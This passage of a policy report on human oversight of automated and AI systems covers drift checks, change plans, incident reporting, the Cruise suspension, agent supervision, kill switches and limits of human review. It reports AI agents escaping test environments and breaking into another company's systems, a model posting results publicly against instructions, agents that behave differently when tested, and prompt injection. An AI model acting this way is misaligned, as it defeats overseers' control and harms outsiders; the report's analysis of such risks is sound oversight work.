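Drift is a fall in performance that occurs because the world has changed while the software has stayed the same. If a large employer switched from monthly to weekly pay, for example, benefits office software built for one payslip a month would start to misread people's income. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in Epic's new version, but they watched it for less than six months.

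The office could look for drift by having experienced staff decide 200 random claims again each month, without seeing the software's answers. If the software is still wrong 5% of the time, they should find about 10 errors. The office might treat 17 or more as an alarm, which would happen by chance about one month in 40. If the true error rate had doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off about four months out of five. The checks take 40 hours a month. The office would still need larger samples for small groups such as self-employed claimants.

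#### Updates and the FDA's change plans

An update can make earlier test results invalid. A new version may make fewer errors overall but more of a particular kind, and caseworkers may need retraining. The safest rule is not to rely on earlier results unless the new version has passed the same tests on fresh cases, but fully reviewing every small correction would delay improvements that patients or claimants need.

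The FDA deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer describes its future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and if the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- the method for making and testing it, including the results it must achieve
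- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will control the risks

The maker of the eye-screening software described earlier might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require a test on several hundred new patients and forbid the update if sensitivity or specificity fell short of its original goal. Teaching the software to detect glaucoma would change the device's purpose, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

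These plans let the regulator approve the test before anyone knows the result. The manufacturer still runs the test and decides whether the software passed, so inspectors need to see the failures as well as the successes. The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning after sale may change without one in ways the provider specified and documented in the first assessment. The benefits office's contract could likewise list the updates the company may install after an agreed test and require the office's consent for any others.

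#### Reporting incidents

Once the high-risk duties apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a wrongful refusal of benefits. Reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office.

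Providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template that *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as voluntary. If the Commission publishes at the deadline, providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody notices, and a claimant may never learn that software misread a payslip. Few reports from the benefits office could mean that it makes few mistakes, or that people do not know how to complain. The authority also needs to know how many decisions the system made, because ten incidents in 1,000 cases are much more alarming than ten in a million.

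#### Deciding in advance when to stop

After release, an organisation comes to depend on a system and has reasons to explain away a bad result, or to relax a limit as British police chiefs did with face recognition. It is more likely to act on a limit if it agreed to the limit before release and gave somebody the job of enforcing it. The benefits office might agree to these limits.

| Trigger | What the office does that day | What must happen before a restart |
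|---|---|---|
| Staff find 17 or more errors in the monthly sample of 200 | Caseworkers decide refusals without the software | The company finds the cause, and the repaired version passes the original release test |
| The software stops a payment because it has merged two people's records | The fraud flag loses its power to stop payments | Staff check every payment it has stopped since the last update |
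| The company installs an update without notice | The office goes back to the previous version | The new version passes the office's own test |
| The company hides or misstates a failure | The office stops using the software | The regulator decides again from complete records |

Some of these triggers depend on a rate and others on a single event. Using a rate keeps the office from overreacting to one unlucky case. But one merged record is enough to reveal a fault that may affect anyone who shares a name with someone else, so waiting for the monthly figures would be a mistake.

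### How Cruise lost its permits

California's treatment of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows why a regulator needs both kinds of trigger. In August 2023 the state's public utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the department's investigation, and the company agreed.

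On 2 October, a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and, after the car stopped, tried to pull over to the kerb. The car dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Stopping after a crash and then moving out of traffic is normally the right response, because it puts the car in its safe state. Here, the software did not detect that a person was under the car. Reconstructions of crashes between human drivers would be unlikely to test for this, because most drivers who had hit someone would get out and look. One injury would not have exceeded a reasonable limit on crashes per million miles either. But the crash revealed a dangerous response that every car in the fleet might repeat, and Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

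The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

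A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. The staff had not mentioned the dragging and expected the video to show it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

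Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver on board during the suspension, so it could still have gathered evidence for a return. The DMV had needed the company's own recordings to see what its car had done. A regulator that relies on a company's records can hardly judge whether a repair is adequate if it can't trust them, so a misleading report should be grounds for suspension even when the crash figures look good.

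## What changes when the system is an AI agent that acts in many steps?

The tests and safeguards described so far depend on being able to count cases. For example, the software refuses a claim, a caseworker looks at it, and an auditor can later check whether the software and the caseworker were each right. But an AI agent may turn a single instruction into hundreds of actions, few of which look like a decision about anybody.

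Suppose the invented benefits office uses an agent to follow up on its fraud flags, and a supervisor tells it to clear the month's 500 flags. For each flag, the agent takes an average of 12 actions, such as opening the file, searching tax records, comparing payslips, writing to the claimant and updating the record. The supervisor's single instruction therefore leads to 6,000 actions.

Errors build up over a sequence like this. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result, it will finish 89% of 12-step tasks correctly, 37% of 100-step tasks and only 5% of 300-step tasks. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better, but some mistakes are hard to notice later. If at step 2 the agent opens the file of a different person with the same name, it can carry out the next ten steps correctly, and a reviewer who checks only step 9 will find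 nothing wrong.

Even a reviewer who reads every action can miss a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. In the benefits office, the agent might look up a claimant's employer, draft a standard income enquiry and send it. Each action is routine, but together they reveal to the employer that a member of staff is claiming benefits.

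OpenAI built a monitor that reads an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent told not to contact employers may therefore be less likely to follow that instruction by its two-hundredth action, so the office should also remove the agent's ability to write to them.

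### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action as a safeguard can cause approval fatigue, in which frequent requests wear down people's attention until they click "approve" without reading. At one minute each, 6,000 approvals a month would take 100 hours. At five seconds each they would take about eight hours, and a busy caseworker will drift towards the faster pace.

*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén, this figure doesn't show how well people catch errors, because nearly everything the agent proposed may have been harmless. An auditor could learn more by planting harmful proposals among the requests in a test copy of the system and counting how many of them users reject.

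Software can approve some actions in place of a person. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, considers Claude Code's "auto mode" safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The benefits office's agent reads documents from strangers all day, so the office can't easily avoid this risk.

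Asking for fewer approvals would help more. Suppose two of the 12 actions on each flag, sending a letter and stopping a payment, are hard to undo. If only those needed approval, there would be 1,000 requests a month. A caseworker could spend three minutes on each and still need only 50 hours, half the time it would take to approve every action at one minute each.

The agent should not decide which actions count as serious. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action, and that an agent with its own aims might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The payment system can instead refuse any stop order that lacks a caseworker's approval.

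### How people supervise agents in practice

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Anthropic's study of new and experienced Claude Code users, which also measured how long the agent worked without stopping. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. An average would hide these long runs, which matter most to an auditor.

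Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The reasons for stopping varied:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
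| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

An interruption count offered as proof of oversight therefore includes many things besides caught errors. Claude's questions are useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking them at the right moments. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong file has no reason to ask if it is confident the file is the right one.

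Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Anthropic could not link the actions into whole tasks or see whether anyone reviewed the results afterwards.

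Some actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. They made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions. At that rate, an agent that took 300 actions would take two or three that nobody could undo. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. A benefits office or a hospital would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

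Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but approval fatigue supports its conclusion, since the more actions people must approve, the less carefully they are likely to check each one. The argument is much weaker for the few actions that cannot be reversed, because stepping in afterwards is too late.

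### Questions about accounts, tools and traces

An agent's instructions describe what it ought to do. Its permissions determine what it can do, and an auditor can test them directly.

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which accounts and tools does the agent hold? | Take the list from the system that grants access, then have the agent attempt something outside it on a test copy |
| Which actions need approval? | Try one without approval and see whether anything other than the agent's own instructions blocks it |
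| Which actions are irreversible? | Ask staff to undo one of each kind, including any copies that have left the organisation |
| What does the log contain? | Pick a finished task and reconstruct it from the log alone |
| Who can halt the agent? | Ask the person on duty at night to do it |
| How fast does the halt work? | Start the clock at the first unwanted action and count the actions that follow |
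| What keeps running afterwards? | Look for scheduled jobs, queued messages and other agents that the first one started |

The agent needs its own account. If it works through a caseworker's login, it can do everything the caseworker may do, and the log will record its actions as the caseworker's. It should also have only the access its current task needs. An agent that can both read claimants' letters and release money is far more dangerous than two agents that each do one of these things, provided the first cannot give orders to the second.

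An agent's log should record more than its actions. Shepherdson (2026), in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, advises also keeping the original instruction, the sources the agent relied on, the tools it used and its reason for passing a case to a person. Without the sources, a reviewer can see that the agent closed a fraud flag but not whether it had read the right payslip. Shepherdson, who runs a training company, also warns against expecting a manager to supervise ten agents on top of a normal job. The caseload calculation for the benefits office applies here too, with the number of agents and their requests replacing refusals.

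It can be harder than it looks to tell which actions are reversible. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also submitted them to a public website, following the task's published rules. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this didn't undo the disclosure, because other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

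### What does "level 4" mean?

Providers may answer a question about autonomy with a level from a published scale, but the number means little without the name of the scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), a paper on rating agents by inspecting their code, compares several scales, including the car industry's levels from the engineering body SAE, a scale of human oversight, and a scale based on task length from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Level 4 means something different on each of these scales and on the one by Feng and colleagues.

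| Scale | What increases with the level | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How little the user has to do | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| SAE, for cars | How much of the driving the car does | The car handles its own failures |
| Human oversight of AI | How little say a person has beforehand | The system acts and then informs a person |
| METR | The length of task the system can do | A day's work, such as reproducing a machine learning paper |

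The METR scale measures ability, so an agent could reach level 4 on it even if a person approved every step. Scales also use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one that calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the AI does most of the work.

An auditor can learn more from a description that separates different kinds of authority. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its five levels on four questions: who carries out the task, who breaks it into parts, who starts it, and who may change how people and AI work together. The benefits office's agent breaks its task into parts and carries them out, but only a supervisor can start the task. If an update let the agent open fraud inquiries without a supervisor,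 its authority would grow considerably, although each inquiry might look the same as before.

Organisations have begun to tie controls to levels of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. This is a reasonable starting point, but Feng and colleagues show that a level can mislead: an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is classed a level below one that needs no click, yet is about as risky.

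Under one proposal, an outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. To set the level, a tester would first let the agent work alone, then add more human help in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a regulator also has to know how much control the user keeps. An agent that needs no help might leave its user plenty of control or none.

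Official guidance focuses more on limiting an agent's autonomy than on classifying it by level. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before use, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started a standards initiative for agents the following month. It includes work on agent security and on how other systems can identify an agent. Reliable identification would help auditors a great deal, because an office cannot limit or trace an agent if the payment system cannot distinguish it from an ordinary user.

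### Testing a 35-second halt

OpenAI has stated a verifiable halt time. Its central system, Control Room, can cut off a model's output in the company's research work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, Control Room takes at most 35 seconds after receiving a stop instruction to prevent a job from making further progress.

Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop instruction, permission is denied, so the job halts whether or not the agent or the researcher's code obeys the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that all requests are refused if Control Room itself fails. This is a sound design because a fault in the stop control stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

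The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the time test for overrides. In August 2026 OpenAI set itself targets for the earlier parts (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under these targets, an agent could keep working for an hour and 35 seconds, of which the halt would take about 1%.

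A real case in September went worse than the targets overall, although detection was quicker than its target. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were confused about whether it should have, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the benefits office's agent took one action every five seconds, it would take seven more in 35 seconds and 1,800 more in two and a half hours.

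Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, should fix the mechanical part of that failure. Confusion about whether to stop could still recur. It caused the longest delay in September, and a test that begins with the stop instruction would miss it. An auditor should start a harmless violation without warning, at the busiest hour and with many jobs running at once, and measure the time from the start of the violation to the last output.

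The auditor also needs to check what keeps running after the halt. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that only the model's output stops, while the job's own code keeps running. A program the model already started might therefore continue. In the benefits office, the agent could have set up a mailing of 300 letters before anyone stopped it, and the printer would keep printing them.

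CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not yet published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alert. The 35-second halt time applies only to research systems. OpenAI uses other means to withdraw models that customers are using, so an office that buys an agent from the company should ask for a separate halt time and test it on its own premises.

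Control Room is one part of a longer process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product.

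An auditor could treat each review as a release decision and ask for the evidence, the threshold and the names of those who agreed. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, which suggests that a review can end in a decision not to release a model yet. The people who may check the reviews belong to OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so none of this replaces an outside examination.

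### What can a test of an agent prove?

During 2026, agents from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reached real outside systems while under test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*), partly because people had misconfigured test environments that were meant to be isolated. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already tightened its controls after an earlier and much larger incident when another in September led it to pause training again.

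Testing an agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. A badly isolated test of ordinary benefits software might send out a few stray letters, but a capable agent may keep looking for a way to finish its task and so find gaps that its testers did not know about. The test environment therefore needs its own access limits, logs and way to halt the agent, and someone outside the team that built it should confirm that it is isolated before the agent starts.

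Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble real use. If the agent can tell the two apart and behaves differently, even 30,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of its failure rate in real use. A failure in testing is still useful evidence, because it shows that the agent can fail in that way.

Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. When OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks, the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and reran the model with new safeguards in a small set of the same situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be less severe. OpenAI also replayed the record of its July incident through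 its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems.

Both replays are good evidence that the same failure would now be detected sooner. They are weaker evidence that a different failure would be, because the engineers built the safeguards already knowing what had gone wrong in this one.

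For the benefits office, this is a reason to expand the agent's permissions in steps, using evidence from real work. In the first months, the agent could read files and draft letters, while caseworkers sent them. The auditor would compare the agent's logs from live cases with its logs from the test, looking for tools it had not used in the test, longer runs or attempts to get around a refusal. If the auditor found any of these, the test would no longer justify letting the agent send letters, let alone stop a payment.

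## When can human oversight not make up for a weak system?

An organisation with a weak system can promise that its staff will catch the mistakes. In the invented benefits office, managers might say that a few wrong refusals don't matter because a caseworker checks each one. This promise is easy to make, and most of the rules described earlier encourage it. The first argument against relying on it comes from the organisation's reason for buying the software.

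### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check the machine's work. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she concluded that the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, and called this "an impossible task". Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), adds that evaluating a system's prediction is harder than making one's own.

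Suppose the software decides 5% of claims wrongly, caseworkers working alone decide 8% wrongly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A caseworker who judges every claim independently will disagree with the software on about 12% of them. The software will be right in 62% of those disagreements (7.6% of all claims), and she will be right in the rest (4.6% of all claims). If she always trusted her own judgement, she would raise the error rate from 5% to 8%.

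The argument is weaker when the person knows something the system does not. A caseworker who has heard by phone that an employer went bankrupt has a good reason to disagree with the software, even if it is usually more accurate than she is. This justifies asking caseworkers to add missing facts, but not expecting them to find every kind of error.

### From failed oversight to misplaced blame

Green examined 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms and compared their demands with research on what people do. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight generally require that people understand the system, have the authority to override it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

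American judges can already override an algorithm's advice. Green cites evidence that they frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Even people who don't simply follow an algorithm tend to give more weight to whatever it emphasises, such as the risk of reoffending.

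Green then argues that when a government requires oversight that doesn't work, the requirement reassures people, so the government can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and in that case the concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply. Green argues that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

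Finally, the requirement shifts blame to the person nearest the decision. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, but Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible because they decided to put it into use.

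Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". While a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, but Elish's point still applies because other people had removed the safeguards against an inattentive driver. An auditor can check whether an organisation changed anything apart from the operator after its last few serious failures.

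### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments to doctors. The EDPS says IBM relied on oncologists to catch the system's errors, although many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. It also says that some patients received potentially harmful treatments, but its source for the case is a post on the blogging site Medium.

The original reporting, by the medical news site STAT, supports the criticism of the product but not the claim of harm. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, internal IBM slides recorded that the company's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Fortune (2018), summarising STAT's findings, said no patients were harmed.

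The slides largely attributed the problems to Watson's training. Engineers and doctors had used a small number of invented cases and the preferences of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM said that STAT's account was neither accurate nor timely and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products.

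Some doctors did notice the errors. The Daily Beast quotes a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM executives, in cruder language, that the product was worthless and that the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that it would improve. Such oversight may protect patients, but a tool whose advice doctors have to reject mostly adds to their work.

Nobody could say how many errors doctors caught overall. STAT's 2017 investigation, quoted in Cancer Health, found that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients. Without such studies, the lack of known harm is weak evidence that doctors caught every dangerous recommendation. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, told STAT that a company should have to prove safety and efficacy first (quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *IBM pitched Watson as a revolution in cancer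 care. It’s nowhere close*).

### Reasons to keep people involved

Human involvement can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Someone who has lost an income may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can understand them and is accountable for the result. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual context need human judgement, and that people need a way to challenge automated decisions.

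Human oversight can offer a claimant dignity and a hearing only if the person overseeing the system listens and can change the outcome. A caseworker who signs 200 refusals without reading them offers neither, so the office can't defend the signatures on those grounds.

Well-designed review can also reduce errors. In the invented good month, the caseworkers cut the error rate from 5% to 4%. Green says how far such improvements can go is an open empirical question, and mentions one promising method, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's. The experiments described earlier, several of them newer than Green's article, found that some arrangements helped and others did harm. These results give a regulator good reason to reject untested oversight, but no good reason to ignore an office's measurements of its own oversight.

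Measurement also helps with a contradiction in official guidance, under which an office could fall short whether its staff override a system rarely or often. Some regulators suspect rubber-stamping if staff nearly always agree with a system, which Green says amounts to expecting routine disagreement. But under the EDPS's checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention should stay out of production until the institution has dealt with the risks.

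Auditors can measure how often caseworkers catch the software's errors (the catch rate) and how often they override it when it is right (the wrongful override rate). If caseworkers often correct real errors, the software isn't ready, but if they rarely override it because it is rarely wrong, there may be no problem.

### Doubts among financial regulators

In 2026, officials who oversee banks and markets began to question human approval as a general safeguard, mainly because AI agents act too quickly and too often for people to review each action. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, said in a consultation report the same month that real-time human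 monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents.

A month earlier, Alexander had reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) that executives at both bodies thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Firms made similar points at Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Banks and insurers have an interest in fewer manual checks, but the calculations about approving agents' actions support their view here.

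Accountability alone does not solve the problem, because a manager who is accountable for an agent that nobody can control may become another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. Accountability has to reach the people who decided to deploy the system, set its limits and staffed its supervision. The FSB's draft practices make the board and senior management responsible for AI adoption, and say that people remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

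### What can a regulator require instead?

#### A justification before use

Green proposes requiring a public agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, then how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Software is trustworthy in this sense if rigorous tests support its use for the particular task, outsiders can examine its code and training data, and the evidence is strong enough for the stakes.

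In the benefits office, checking income against a limit needs little discretion, so trustworthy software could do most of the work. Deciding whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment needs much more discretion, so a caseworker should decide. The office should add software to that task only if tests show that it improves the caseworker's decisions. If the software is untrustworthy, the caseworker should decide without it.

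The agency would have to test the people and the system together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would publish the results and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body had approved. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The process would be slow, and councillors may struggle to judge technical evidence that the agency has chosen. But it would record the decision to use the system and who made it.

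#### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Johann Laux, who later developed the gate and switch test with Baum, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust. His 2023 article sets out six principles, which the EDPS summarises. The second column below applies them to the benefits office.

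| Laux's principle | What the office could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish why it needs the software and what it expects to gain |
| Periodic mandates | Replace or rotate its auditors after a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | Have more than one person or body oversee the system |
| Limited competence | Give each oversight body a narrow task, so that none controls the whole process |
| Justiciability and accountability | Make sure claimants can challenge the decision and its oversight in court |
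| Transparency | Publish how the review works and how well it performed in tests |

Laux acknowledges that these arrangements would not remove all risk from AI systems. The EDPS adds that the arrangements may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, because reviewers who share the same expectations can make the same mistake.

#### Two independent reviewers

The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The two reviewers can work in parallel, as in the blind review described earlier, or in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first reviewer's decision. Sequential review suits slow administrative decisions.

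Adding a second caseworker may help less than it seems. In the good month, one caseworker per claim cut the software's 500 errors to 400. If two caseworkers check each claim, either can override the software, and their mistakes are independent, they catch 64% of the errors instead of 40%, but they also wrongly override about 199 correct decisions instead of 100. That leaves 379 errors, only 21 fewer than with one caseworker, and takes twice as much checking.

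The caseworkers' mistakes may well not be independent. If half the software's errors are impossible to see on the screen and each caseworker catches 80% of the rest, one caseworker still catches 40% of all errors, but two catch only 48%. The office would then end up with about 459 errors, more than with one reviewer. A third person who settles disagreements could prevent some of the spoiled decisions, but adding reviewers cannot help them find an error that does not appear on the screen.

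#### Fixed limits

A limit on what the system can do works even when nobody is watching. For agents that handle money, the FSB suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and no direct access to payment systems. The benefits office could stop the software from refusing claims from people with foreign pensions, or limit it to holding 20 payments a day, after which a supervisor has to investigate.

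Limits like these restrict how much damage a fault can do, but they don't make individual decisions better. A daily cap of 20 suspensions could still allow 20 wrongful ones, all affecting the same small group.

#### Appeals

An appeal lets the person affected contest the decision and present facts that neither the software nor the caseworker had. It needs a clear notice, specific reasons and a reviewer who is free to disagree with the first decision. If losing the money would do serious harm, payments should continue until the appeal ends.

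However, appeals correct only the errors that somebody challenges. If the office wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 of them appeal and 15 win, the other 85 remain wrongly refused. A regulator should therefore treat appeals as a right and a source of evidence about errors, but not as a substitute for accurate decisions.

#### Refusal

Some systems should not be used, however good the oversight is. The EDPS says that organisations should reject problematic systems such as emotion recognition in recruitment, and that governments must prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. Green makes the same point about systems whose purpose is unjust. Unlawful surveillance remains unlawful even if a careful operator corrects every wrong match. People disagree about which uses to rule out. Green, for example, wants a ban on police face recognition, while the British government plans to expand it under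 new safeguards.

Failing to adopt AI can also create risk, for instance in detecting fraud. The FSB makes this observation, and Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, commends it for doing so in *Response to Consultation*. Green responds to a similar worry by arguing that rejecting one algorithm need not mean leaving a bad process unchanged. The benefits office could hire more caseworkers or simplify a rule that both people and software keep getting wrong.

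### When waiting for approval does the harm

Human approval makes some systems more dangerous. A residual current device in a fuse box cuts the power within a fraction of a second when electricity leaks to earth, which may mean that it is passing through someone's body. If someone had to approve the cut first, the person being shocked could die. Emergency brakes and the valves that shut off gas when a flame goes out also act without waiting for approval. Breeden raises the possibility of similar circuit breakers for financial markets, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

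People still oversee this kind of cut-out, but they do it before and after the device acts. Engineers set the trip level and test the device in advance, and someone finds the cause before restoring the power. The automatic action should be narrow and lead to a safe state, and a false alarm should do much less harm than a missed danger. False alarms can also be dangerous, as with sudden braking, so a regulator needs evidence on both false alarms and missed dangers.

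An automatic action is justified only when the harm it prevents would happen before a person could respond. The benefits office's fraud flag does not meet this test, though the office might call it a safety cut-out for public money. The office can usually wait two days for a caseworker to review the case, and stopping a payment can cause an honest claimant to lose their home.

### Assess the system as if nobody were watching

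A regulator can combine these arguments into a test with two steps. The first is to assess the system with the human catch rate set to zero, as if operators corrected none of its errors. The second is to assess it again with the catch rate that somebody has measured in realistic work. If *N* is the number of harmful errors the system makes and *c* is the catch rate, the number that get through is

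***N* × (1 − *c*)**

Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 100 of every 10,000 claims.

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Wrongful refusals that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The assumption that nobody catches anything | 100 |
| 40%, plausibly 30% to 50% | A test with 100 seeded errors | 60, plausibly 50 to 70 |
| 90% | The office's own estimate, without a test | 10 |

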